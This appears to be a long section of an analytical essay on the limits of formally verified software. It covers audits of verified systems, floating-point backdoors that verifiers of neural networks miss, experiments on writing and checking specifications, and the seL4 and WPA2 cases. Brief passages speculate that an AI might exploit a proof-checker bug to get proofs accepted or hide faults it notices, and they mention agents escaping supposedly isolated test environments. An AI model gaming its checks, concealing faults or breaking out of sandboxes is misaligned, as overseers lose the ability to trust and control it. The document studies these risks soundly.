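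In the sum of failure probabilities, the chance of a policy violation inside the formal model falls to zero. The chance that the system behaves in ways the formal model doesn't cover no longer depends on predicting the AI's requests, but it still includes every effect that bypasses the interface. The chance of a harmful but permitted outcome is unchanged, and for an agent with powerful tools it may be most of the total.

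Engineers can shrink that last term by permitting the agent to do less. An agent that is only allowed to read order files can do little damage through its interface, but it can't run a warehouse. Once engineers give it the tool that moves the cart, they need to know which movements are safe, so the policy must again account for people, brakes and fire exits.

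## Audits of systems that had been formally verified

The PocketFlow proof depends on a compiler, an operating system and a policy that somebody wrote. Every formal guarantee has dependencies like these, and researchers have tested them by searching for faults in software that other people had already verified. They usually record whether each fault lay in the proved code, the specification, the unverified code that connects the proved part to everything else, or the tools, including the verifier, the compiler and the libraries that the program runs on.

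A proof guarantees that code meets its specification, provided the connecting code and the tools are correct. So if auditors find nothing wrong with the proved code, the specification was probably strict enough, and the verifier reliable enough, to keep out the kinds of fault they were looking for.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs a service on several servers so that it keeps working when some of them crash. The servers follow a protocol that keeps their copies of the data in agreement, and these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) audited three research prototypes that came with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one, and Chapar is a data store in which nobody should see an effect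 before its cause. Each has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code.

The team read the code, wrote test cases and built a fuzzer, a program that automatically subjects software to unusual conditions. The fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a fault in one system, they checked the other two for it. They searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols.

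"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 faults. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the thin unverified code between the proved part and the network or disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. It reports none in the protocols.

Most of the shim faults were small model gaps, caused by wrong assumptions about the systems' environment. Verdi's programmers assumed that a single call to the network would return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Chapar's servers accepted duplicate packets, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi also erased its previous backup before safely writing the next one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Nine of the 11 shim faults made servers crash or hang.

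One of these faults is hard to classify. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and then tried to recover, the lead server ran out of memory for nested function calls and crashed. The function that failed came from verified code, but Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim fault because the proof didn't cover memory use. That is fair, though the distinction might not matter to an operator whose lead server had crashed.

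IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server discarded duplicates anyway, but when the auditors disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't regard it as a bug. In Chapar, a test meant to catch consistency errors repeated a condition that the program had just checked, so it could never fail and was as vacuous as the PocketFlow rule about an empty list of tool calls.

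The tool faults were more alarming. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output at the summary line, so it missed any later message that the prover had crashed. The same package contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. Together, these faults led the build program to accept anything as verified, including a program that asserted a false statement. Neither fault was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

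The specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. Their small size makes them easier to test, and Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit that detects 13 of the 16 faults. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim faults.

For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, including etcd and Cassandra. Of the 555 reports, 12 concerned the protocol, with at least one in each system. They declined to compare total bug counts with those of the verified prototypes, because the unverified systems have many more users and include features the prototypes lack.

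One can roughly compare proportions instead. Of the 58 reports about communication, recovery, logging and the protocol, which are the parts most like the prototypes, 12 concerned the protocol. If faults in the prototypes had divided in the same way, the chance of finding all 11 outside the protocol would have been about 8 per cent. That is only suggestive by itself, but it is more convincing because the auditors spent months looking for protocol faults in particular.

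In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that formally verified systems should be compared with software checked by other techniques, given the same resources. That is the right comparison for someone with a fixed budget, but it can't be made from the study. Perhaps the same effort spent on testing would have removed the protocol faults too.

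### A verified compiler and ten others

A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and a translation mistake can silently break a program whose source code is correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested 11 C compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation correct. The study comes closer to a fair comparison of verified and unverified software because it used the same tool on both.

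The tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, and a program that relies on any of them has no single correct result, so Csmith avoids them all. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting executables and compared their outputs. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it was probably wrong.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In CompCert, a formally verified compiler, six mistranslations came from the unverified front end, which reads the source code. In one of them, the compiled program evaluated a comparison as false when it should have found that −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two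 further bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits available. The assembler rejected the instruction, so it never produced a wrong result. The testing also found a handful of crashes in CompCert.

CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time. The researchers had found bugs in the middle stages of all ten other compilers, where much of the optimisation happens, but none in CompCert's. This is probably the best evidence for proof, because the unverified compilers failed the same kind of test.

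Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, text strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so its tests are not evidence about how CompCert handles those. Testing and repair also greatly reduced errors in LLVM, an unverified compiler. In a separate experiment with a million random programs, LLVM 2.8 mistranslated only about two, whereas an earlier version had mistranslated over 7 per cent. LLVM's developers had by then fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found, so a different test might have shown a higher error rate.

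### Software that AI agents wrote and proved

AI has recently made proofs much easier to write. Lean (2026), a presentation from the project behind the Lean programming language and proof assistant, describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed the library's test suite and proved the new code correct. The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original.

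*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an audit of this library, lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then asked a Claude agent to attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, wrote 48 exploit files by hand and executed the code 105,823,818 times. It found no memory errors in the library's own code.

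It did find two faults elsewhere. The library's ZIP archive reader, which no theorem covered, used the file size stated in the archive without checking it. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, but it computes this sum as a 64-bit number, which wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them.

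The clean result for the library's own code is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. Fuzzers of this kind mainly detect crashes and memory errors, so a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes without crashing could have passed the same tests. A memory-safe language also prevents most memory errors without any proof about compression. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, gave much of the credit to Lean's type system.

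The theorem also applies only to files that the library's own compressor produced, so it doesn't cover the other files an attacker would send. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The developers proved further facts about the compression format, which presumably rule out this do-nothing version, but a reader who saw only the headline theorem wouldn't know that.

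In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a fault that let Lean accept a false proof. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a low-level function for extracting part of a text string that behaved differently in Lean's logical definition and its compiled code. If a program asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. The researchers combined the two results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Since anything follows from a contradiction, they used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

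The fault was outside Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step. The false proof used an optional command that runs compiled code and trusts the answer, so the proof also depended on the compiler being correct. Lean lists this dependence as an extra axiom when a user asks what a proof relies on. Its developers fixed the memory problem in about three hours and the rest in five days. They say several independent kernels now exist, so users can check a proof with more than one, but users who don't want to trust the compiler must also reject proofs that use the extra axiom.

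Trail of Bits came across the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Attackers could presumably use AI to find such faults too. An AI system trained to get its proofs accepted might even find one by chance and use it, without anybody intending it to cheat.

### A dispute over verified cryptography

A more bitter dispute concerns libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reported 13 vulnerabilities that had escaped formal verification, nine of them in unverified code. One made the library order bytes differently on different platforms, which caused decryption failures in a component of the messaging app Signal. By April, Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, had counted 16 vulnerabilities in six projects. Its paper *The Verification Facade* (2026) sorts them into bugs in unverified wrappers, wrong specifications,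 false proofs and unsound axioms.

Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* agrees with much of this. It reports that, over a decade of projects, bugs kept appearing in wrappers, platform stubs and interface code, while large verified components stayed free of them. It recommends as much manual review and testing for verified libraries as for any others. But Cryspen also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. Symbolic Software, which like Cryspen has an interest in the outcome, disputes that claim in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) and complains that the developers blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes.

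They may partly mean different things by "verified code". If it means code with a valid proof of the right specification, it can hardly contain bugs, so the claim is safe but not very informative. If it means code that the developers present as verified, a wrong specification or a false axiom counts as a bug. The wider meaning seems more useful to people choosing a library, since they can't easily check which functions have proofs or what the proofs assume.

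Kobeissi also criticised hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code through 35 phases into F*, the language in which its developers do the proofs. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies cases where the translation distorts the original, so a theorem may be true of the F* version but false of the Rust program that people run.

### Where the faults gather and how many remain

Leaving aside the disputed libraries, the audits located 26 faults:

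| Audit | Proved part | Specification | Unverified code around it | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues, three distributed systems | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Yang and colleagues, CompCert mistranslations | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| kirancodes.me, lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Eighteen of the 26 bugs were in or around unverified code. Only four were in specifications, but this is probably an underestimate because of how the auditors searched. A fuzzer can detect a crash in any program, whatever the program is for, but finding a bad specification takes someone who knows what the users wanted. Csmith exposed the gap in the PowerPC description only because CompCert's output failed in the next tool.

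The counts also don't measure how many faults remain. If the runs were independent samples, 105.8 million clean runs would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about three runs in 100 million cause a memory error. But attackers don't choose inputs at random. The overflow in Lean's runtime occurs only for the 24 largest of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sizes that a 64-bit number can express. An attacker who had read the code could trigger it on the first attempt, even though sizes chosen at random would almost certainly never do so.

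### Rounding errors in verified neural networks

Verified neural networks have a similar problem in their arithmetic. Verifiers usually prove that an image classifier is robust, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a given image alters its answer. If the warehouse cart recognised people with a camera, such a proof could rule out mistaking a person for a shelf because of slight noise in the picture. Most verifiers prove this for a network that calculates with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits.

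A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, so it can represent 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but rounds 16,777,217 down to it. Calculating 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right therefore gives 0, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1. With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1. The result thus depends on the precision and the order of operations, and *TAO* (2025) notes that the order in a deployed network can vary with scheduling and with how the software combines operations.

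In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to attack verified networks. They took 32 images from each of two standard collections and darkened each one until a verifier called MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then searched for a slightly altered image that the network, when actually run, classified differently. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases across five ways of running the network. The fastest, which also had the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes.

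Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so the failure rate of 82 in 320 doesn't apply to ordinary pictures. The failures do show that the certificates didn't hold for every input. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, didn't certify any of the darkened images from the collection they tested it on, so this attack didn't work against it. But Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN issue false certificates by designing the network themselves.

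Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, using networks built to mislead them. They hid a small sum in a network that recognised handwritten digits. If rounding changed the result, a backdoor made the network give wrong answers. In one version, the trigger was the computer's numerical precision, and the network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11 per cent at the other.

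All ten configurations missed this backdoor. The researchers had designed it to activate at a precision the verifier wasn't using, so an obvious remedy is to verify at the deployed network's precision. The order of operations is harder to deal with. On one graphics processor, a network with a different trigger scored 0.11 per cent when it received images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it received them in groups of ten, because grouping changed the order in which the software added the numbers.

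The hardest test added 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. In that order, the sum is 512. If 2⁵³ comes first and −2⁵³ stays last, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds away each 1, and the sum is 0. Many verifiers calculate lower and upper bounds, rounding them outwards, but they follow only one order of addition. In the original order, both bounds are 512, so the verifier wrongly rules out 0.

All ten configurations also failed this test. They all passed the easiest ordering test, and four passed one of intermediate difficulty, though Szász and colleagues attribute those successes to luck. The hardest backdoor never opened in any of the eight environments they tried, which makes it less of a practical threat than the precision backdoor, but the verifiers didn't guarantee that it would stay shut. The researchers don't offer a verifier that solves the problem, and they expect any solution to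 need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a formally verified certifier for neural networks. The certifier calculates how quickly the gap between two classes' scores can shrink as the image changes. If the leading class is ahead by 5 and the gap can shrink by at most 10 per unit of change, a change of 0.3 can reduce the lead by at most 3, so the classification cannot change. The certifier does this calculation in exact arithmetic, but the network it certifies runs in floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors.

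For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes smaller than about two millionths of a unit. At the usual limits, between 0.141 and 0.3, the search found none among the certified test images. Rounding errors in these networks were tiny compared with the margin by which most images passed, but the certifier had never checked this.

Murray then altered the networks by adding a large number inside each and subtracting its effect at the next layer. The two operations almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1,000,000.03 to 1,000,000, so small signals can disappear. The altered digit classifier lost only 0.07 percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual limit. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two networks, at least 204 and 370 certificates were false,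 or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of each network's certificates respectively.

Murray fixes this by calculating how far rounding could move the network's scores and requiring a correspondingly larger lead. The new certifier rejects every certificate that the attacks had refuted, takes milliseconds per image and loses little certified accuracy except on one collection of colour photographs. ERAN, an older tool that also accounts for rounding, in its standard 32-bit form certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. So over-approximation can close this gap without making the guarantee vacuous, at least for small networks and a standard model of rounding. Murray checked the theory in a theorem prover, but not the separate Python program that issues the certificates, so a programming mistake could still let a false certificate through.

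## Experiments on writing and checking specifications

Advocates expect people to find the faulty specifications that a fuzzer misses. Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a formal specification is fully explicit, so many people can audit it. By contrast, it isn't clear how a written "constitution" affects the behaviour of a model trained on it. Ammann also expects AI to help people notice what a specification leaves out. Researchers have tested versions of both claims, mostly on simple games and short programs.

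### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants to sort lists of numbers and writes the specification "the output is in order", meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof takes one line, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. If the programmer adds that the output must have the same elements as the input, that program fails on every input except an empty list.

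The second rule must also require that each number appear equally often in both lists. If it required only that every number in one list appear somewhere in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still satisfy the rule.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from FVAPPS, a collection of 4,715 programming problems with AI-written specifications. The problem is to find the lowest cost of winning every vote in an election where some voters will follow others for free. The specification requires the answer to be at least zero, below a certain total, and equal to zero in some simple cases. A program that always returns 0 provably meets these conditions.

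### People checking specifications

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can spot such faults in advance. They recruited 62 adults, mostly from the general public but including some formal-methods researchers. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification that limited how the blue team's robots could move. They then decided whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases after instructions and practice with feedback.

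The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must happen and when, such as "reach the flag within 20 steps". Some participants saw a given rule as a formula, others as English text or a decision tree. The format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem.

On average, participants were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. They tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. In a safety audit, approving a bad specification is more dangerous than rejecting a good one.

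The experiment had no untrained control group, so it can't show the effect of training. Participants who were already more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, with a rank correlation of 0.28. But the 13 most familiar participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*) tried to improve on this by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". One group had to draw routes that met the specification before answering, a second did the same with software checking the routes, and a third simply answered. The groups scored 66, 67 and 62 per cent respectively, and the differences were not significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took. In the group without software checking, 34 per cent of the routes broke the specification.

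The overall score was 45 per cent in the first study and 65 per cent in the second, where random guessing would score 50. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about 18 per cent of the answers in the first study and 30 per cent in the second. One participant found a promising method: imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

Both experiments used a single session and an unfamiliar game, so engineers checking a system they know well should do better. But their specifications would be longer than those in the first study, which had at most 49 symbols. There is little other evidence. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

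*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gives a more encouraging result. Its participants had no training in logic but were very good at reading and writing temporal-logic queries about how an AI agent drove among other cars. Their main mistakes were confusing "behind" with "in front of" and ignoring some of the constraints. Reading or writing a query is easier than auditing a specification, because a query describes one kind of behaviour, whereas an auditor has to consider everything the specification permits. People seem reasonably good at understanding a rule but much worse at working out all its consequences.

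It may therefore be better to ask people about individual cases. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user can't write temporal logic but labels examples of a robot's behaviour as acceptable or not, and the software discards every candidate formula that disagrees with a label. If each label eliminated half the candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million formulas to one.

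A warehouse manager who saw the cart parked across a fire exit would reject that example immediately. The method avoids people's difficulty with logic, but someone still has to put exits in the model and include the right formula among the candidates.

### How benchmarks score a specification

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean that includes a way to mark specifications written by AI. Each specification has a condition on the input and a condition relating the output to the input. A good output condition accepts all correct outputs and no others. For sorting, requiring only that the output be in order is too weak, because the empty list would pass whatever the input. Requiring each number to be larger than the one before is too strong, because it rejects 1, 3, 3, the correct result of sorting 3, 1, 3.

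The input condition can also be wrong. One task is to remove the element at position k of a list, counting from zero, so k must be less than the list's length. If an AI writes that k must be less than the length minus one, a program could fail on the last element and still meet the specification.

To score an answer, the software first tries to prove that the answer agrees with a reference specification that people wrote or checked. If the proof attempt is inconclusive, the software compares the two on test cases, typically five correct and twelve incorrect per task. A pass may therefore mean only that the tests found no difference.

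CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems by Thakur and colleagues, sets a stricter standard. The AI must write its own specification and then prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. For adding two integers, the hidden specification requires that the result minus x minus y equal zero, and the AI might write that the result equals x + y. A wrong specification can't pass by luck, as it can with tests, but an AI can write a good specification and still fail because it can't find the proof.

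*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) covers three programming languages but supplies the specifications, so its scores measure only coding and proving.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) reran CLEVER in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* with AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The table gives the best score in each study, where the study measured it separately. The VERINA row covers only general-purpose models given one attempt per task.

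| Study | Code | Specification | Proof | Code with its proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, VERINA, 2025 | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% | – |
| Thakur and colleagues, CLEVER, 2025 | 83.2% | 1.9% | – | 8.7% |
| Sosso and colleagues, CLEVER, 2026 | – | 41.6% | – | 92.3% |

The code scores come from running example tests. On VERINA's proofs, a specialised proving model scored 11.2 per cent in one attempt, and the best score rose to 20.1 per cent when models could revise their proofs up to 64 times using Lean's feedback. For CLEVER, the specification column counts specifications proved equivalent to the reference, and the 92.3 per cent covers only problems whose reference was sound. In 2025, the best systems completed the whole process, from English description to proved program, for one of the 161 problems, and in 2026 the best agent did so for 59.

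Better models account for only part of this very large improvement. The 2025 systems had ten minutes per problem, while the 2026 agents could search Lean's mathematical library and go through repeated rounds of proving. The models may also have seen CLEVER's problems in training, because the problems come from HumanEval, a well-known public collection.

The 41.6 per cent figure also understates how well the agents write specifications. They judged up to 98.8 per cent of their own specifications to be valid readings of the problem. This is probably generous because they were marking their own work, though the researchers did inspect Claude's. Claude proved its specification equivalent to the reference for 65 of the 80 problems with sound references, or 81 per cent. The real success rate on short, well-described programs is therefore probably between 81 and 98 per cent.

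### Half the human specifications were wrong

The other 81 problems had faults in their fixed parts. To avoid weak specifications like the election one, CLEVER's annotators had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing one another's. Even so, Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

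This is the best evidence so far on whether explicit specifications can be audited. The people who wrote and reviewed them had overlooked about half the problems, and an earlier study using automatic tests had flagged only 18. The AI agents found far more and supported their claims with arguments or counterexamples. The CLEVER team could recognise each fault once it was explained to them. Hurley and colleagues had similarly suggested that software should look for edge cases and show them to human examiners.

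The agents found these errors while comparing two independently written specifications, which is another remedy engineers can use. In Claude's first run, 59 specifications matched the reference and four attempts ran out of time. Claude blamed the reference for 66 of the 98 disagreements, its own specification for nine, and both for one. In the other 22, it judged both specifications to be defensible readings of the same description. If Claude's judgements are roughly right, nearly every disagreement revealed either a mistake or an ambiguity.

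Two specifications can agree and still share a mistake. For 73 problems, at least one agent proved its specification equivalent to the reference, but the audit had found faults in the reference or supporting definitions for five of them. That is a low rate, but shared mistakes may be more common when copies of the same model write both specifications. Two specifications can also be equivalent because no program could satisfy either.

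Ambiguity is harder to remove. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out all the admissible readings of 105 problems where it hadn't matched the reference even with the improved instructions. Only 15 of the 290 candidates it produced matched, and they covered 11 problems. One English requirement can have several plausible formal versions that aren't equivalent, as *LTLGuard* (2026) also found, and only the person who wanted the program can choose between them.

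*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tries to get that choice from the user by letting people without formal training correct a specification in ordinary language. It treats accurate translation and agreement with the user's intentions as separate goals. This is sensible because an AI can translate a badly worded request accurately and still miss what the user meant.

### Tests for weak specifications

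Engineers can also test a specification by changing a correct answer into an incorrect one and checking whether the specification rejects it. For example, if a sorting program should return 1, 2, 3, they could replace that output with an empty list. A specification that only requires the output to be in order would wrongly accept it. *SpecRL* (2026) uses this test to train an AI, rewarding it for writing specifications that reject more of the incorrect examples.

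A related test uses only correct examples to show that a specification is too weak. When Dafny's verifier checks code that calls a function, it uses only the function's specification. Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in order. If a programmer adds a test asserting that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3, the verifier can't prove the assertion, even if the sorting code is perfect.

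*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a trial that used tests like these. Seven students, each with six weeks' experience of Dafny, completed 85.7 per cent of their tasks when AI helped them write the specifications and other annotations. The sample is tiny, but the method suits people because giving an example of the right answer is much easier than checking a formula.

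Such tests catch only the weaknesses that the examples expose. The safety rule for PocketFlow's document agent passed three automatic checks even though it restricted nothing. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) combines several checks on requirements for dialysis machines, including whether the rules are consistent and whether small changes to them have an effect. The paper acknowledges that a specification can pass some of these checks and still miss part of what its author meant. It warns against using the results in safety-critical applications without independent expert review.

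Asking people whether a specification looks right is less useful. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated one system's AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones, which shows that the specifications were readable and seemed accurate. The students might still have missed faults, since the experts in the capture-the-flag study were just as confident when they were wrong.

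### Whether AI can help in time

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proving, but objected that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification, where he saw much less evidence that AI would help. He expected major help there only with superintelligence, if at all, by which time it would be too late. Ammann replied that AI could soon assist with modelling much as it already assists with programming, by suggesting parts of a model and producing counterexamples.

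Dickson was too pessimistic about AI writing specifications for short programs. In the 2025 VERINA results, the best general-purpose model scored about ten times higher on specifications than on proofs, the opposite of what his argument would suggest. Even the best proof score after repeated revision was less than half that model's specification score. By 2026, agents that were not superintelligent were writing mostly good specifications and finding errors that human reviewers had missed. Dickson was right that proving would improve, and it has improved even faster.

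AI models do less well on software that is closer to real systems. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested them on 303 C functions, whose specifications must also describe how the program uses memory. The best models had only modest success, though they did better when people gave them stronger specifications to start from.

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tests a task closer to modelling. TLA+ is a language for describing how a system, such as a group of servers, moves between states. GPT-5 wrote 26 descriptions with valid syntax, but only seven passed a model checker, a program that explores the system's possible states and looks for violations. GPT-5 worked from a prompt with examples and could not revise its answers as an agent could, so newer agents might well do better.

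None of these experiments required an AI to model an open environment. A VERINA task comes with a description of about 110 words that states the inputs and the required output. The AI does not have to discover that people crouch behind pallets or that a warehouse has fire exits. Dickson's objection is still largely untested for his own examples, human bodies and the spread of misinformation. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) says that researchers have largely not examined the quality of AI-written specifications even for programs.

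Ammann doesn't want AI to take over world modelling completely, because its mistakes or deliberate deception would then enter the model. Human experts would write the models with AI assistance, and people would ideally be able to audit every part. But in the experiments above, people were poor at auditing on their own and did much better when an AI had already found the fault and explained it. Relying on an AI in this way works well for honest mistakes but offers little protection if the AI notices a fault and doesn't report it.

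## Records of deployed systems and demonstration projects

The experiments on specifications used games and short programs, and the auditors chose what to attack. Deployed systems encounter attackers, mountains and pedestrians that nobody selected for a test. Very few of these systems have a formal guarantee covering everything they do, so most of the useful records concern one part of the safety argument, such as whether proved isolation holds in practice or whether a fallback works.

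### A verified kernel under attack

The formally verified kernel seL4 controls which programs on a computer may use which memory and devices. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reported a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C met their specification. Later proofs established that the kernel stops programs from reading or altering one another's data, except through channels the system's designers have opened.

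DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software in HACMS, a programme on secure vehicles that began in 2012. The vehicles included Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. According to *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016), professional attackers could at first have taken over the helicopter almost as easily as a home Wi-Fi network. Engineers then divided its software into partitions and put verified code underneath. In 2015 the attackers got six weeks and more access than a real enemy could expect, including a foothold in one partition, but they couldn't break out of that partition.

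*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a later trial in flight with a safety pilot aboard. The attacks came from a compromised camera and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. They got into some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

Most of the software that the verified kernel separated was itself unverified. Some of it ran on Linux, which is far too large to have been verified. The trials are therefore good evidence for a narrow guarantee about which programs can access which data. A mistake in the flight controls could still have crashed the helicopter even if every theorem about isolation held. The engineers had also reorganised the software and written parts of it in safer languages, so the before-and-after comparison can't determine how much of the improvement came from the proofs.

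Advocates have drawn conclusions of different strengths from HACMS. Ammann wrote in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the programme showed it was feasible to eliminate all exploitable bugs with formal methods. The trials don't support a claim that strong, because a six-week field test without a break-in shows only that attackers of that skill found no way in during that time. In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann claims more modestly that verified components such as seL4 held up under sustained attack on real systems, and that HACMS showed this was possible "in principle", which fits the record well.

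In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in widely used processors. To save time, a processor often starts work before it has determined whether the work is needed or allowed. This work leaves traces that change how long later operations take, and a program can sometimes use those times to infer data it has no permission to read. The proofs for the seL4 kernel cover what its instructions do but not how long the hardware takes to execute them. The kernel's confidentiality theorems therefore remained true, but they didn't establish that data stayed secret on a flawed processor.

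The kernel's developers had already acknowledged this model gap by listing timing among the things their proofs did not cover. Klein's answer to Paulson about what was left to test also included timing. On affected processors, the developers changed how the kernel arranges memory to limit what a program could infer. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) then described an experimental version of seL4 that divides up or clears the parts of the processor that carry such traces. How well it works depends on whether the processor offers a way to clear them.

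The case gives some support to the claim that proofs make assumptions explicit. Anyone who had read seL4's list of assumptions knew where to look when the flaws came out. But they couldn't tell from the list in 2013 how serious the omission would turn out to be, and a buyer who saw only the word "verified" wouldn't have known about it.

Proofs about agent frameworks also assume isolation. In the most visible failures of that assumption in 2026, agents under test reached real systems from environments that their developers believed were isolated, though nobody had proved it. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes incidents involving models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. These failures didn't test a proof, but they show that developers can be badly wrong to trust an unproved boundary.

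### The step missing from the Wi-Fi proof

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gives a formal proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity.

In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed that the WPA2 handshake was vulnerable on a wide range of devices. After the two sides agree on a key, each device installs it by passing it to the routine that encrypts data. That routine numbers its packets, and the encryption is safe only if no number is used twice with the same key. Installing a key resets the numbering, so reinstalling the same key causes numbers to be reused. The formal model didn't specify when a device should install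 the key, so it couldn't represent a device installing the same key more than once, as real devices could be made to do.

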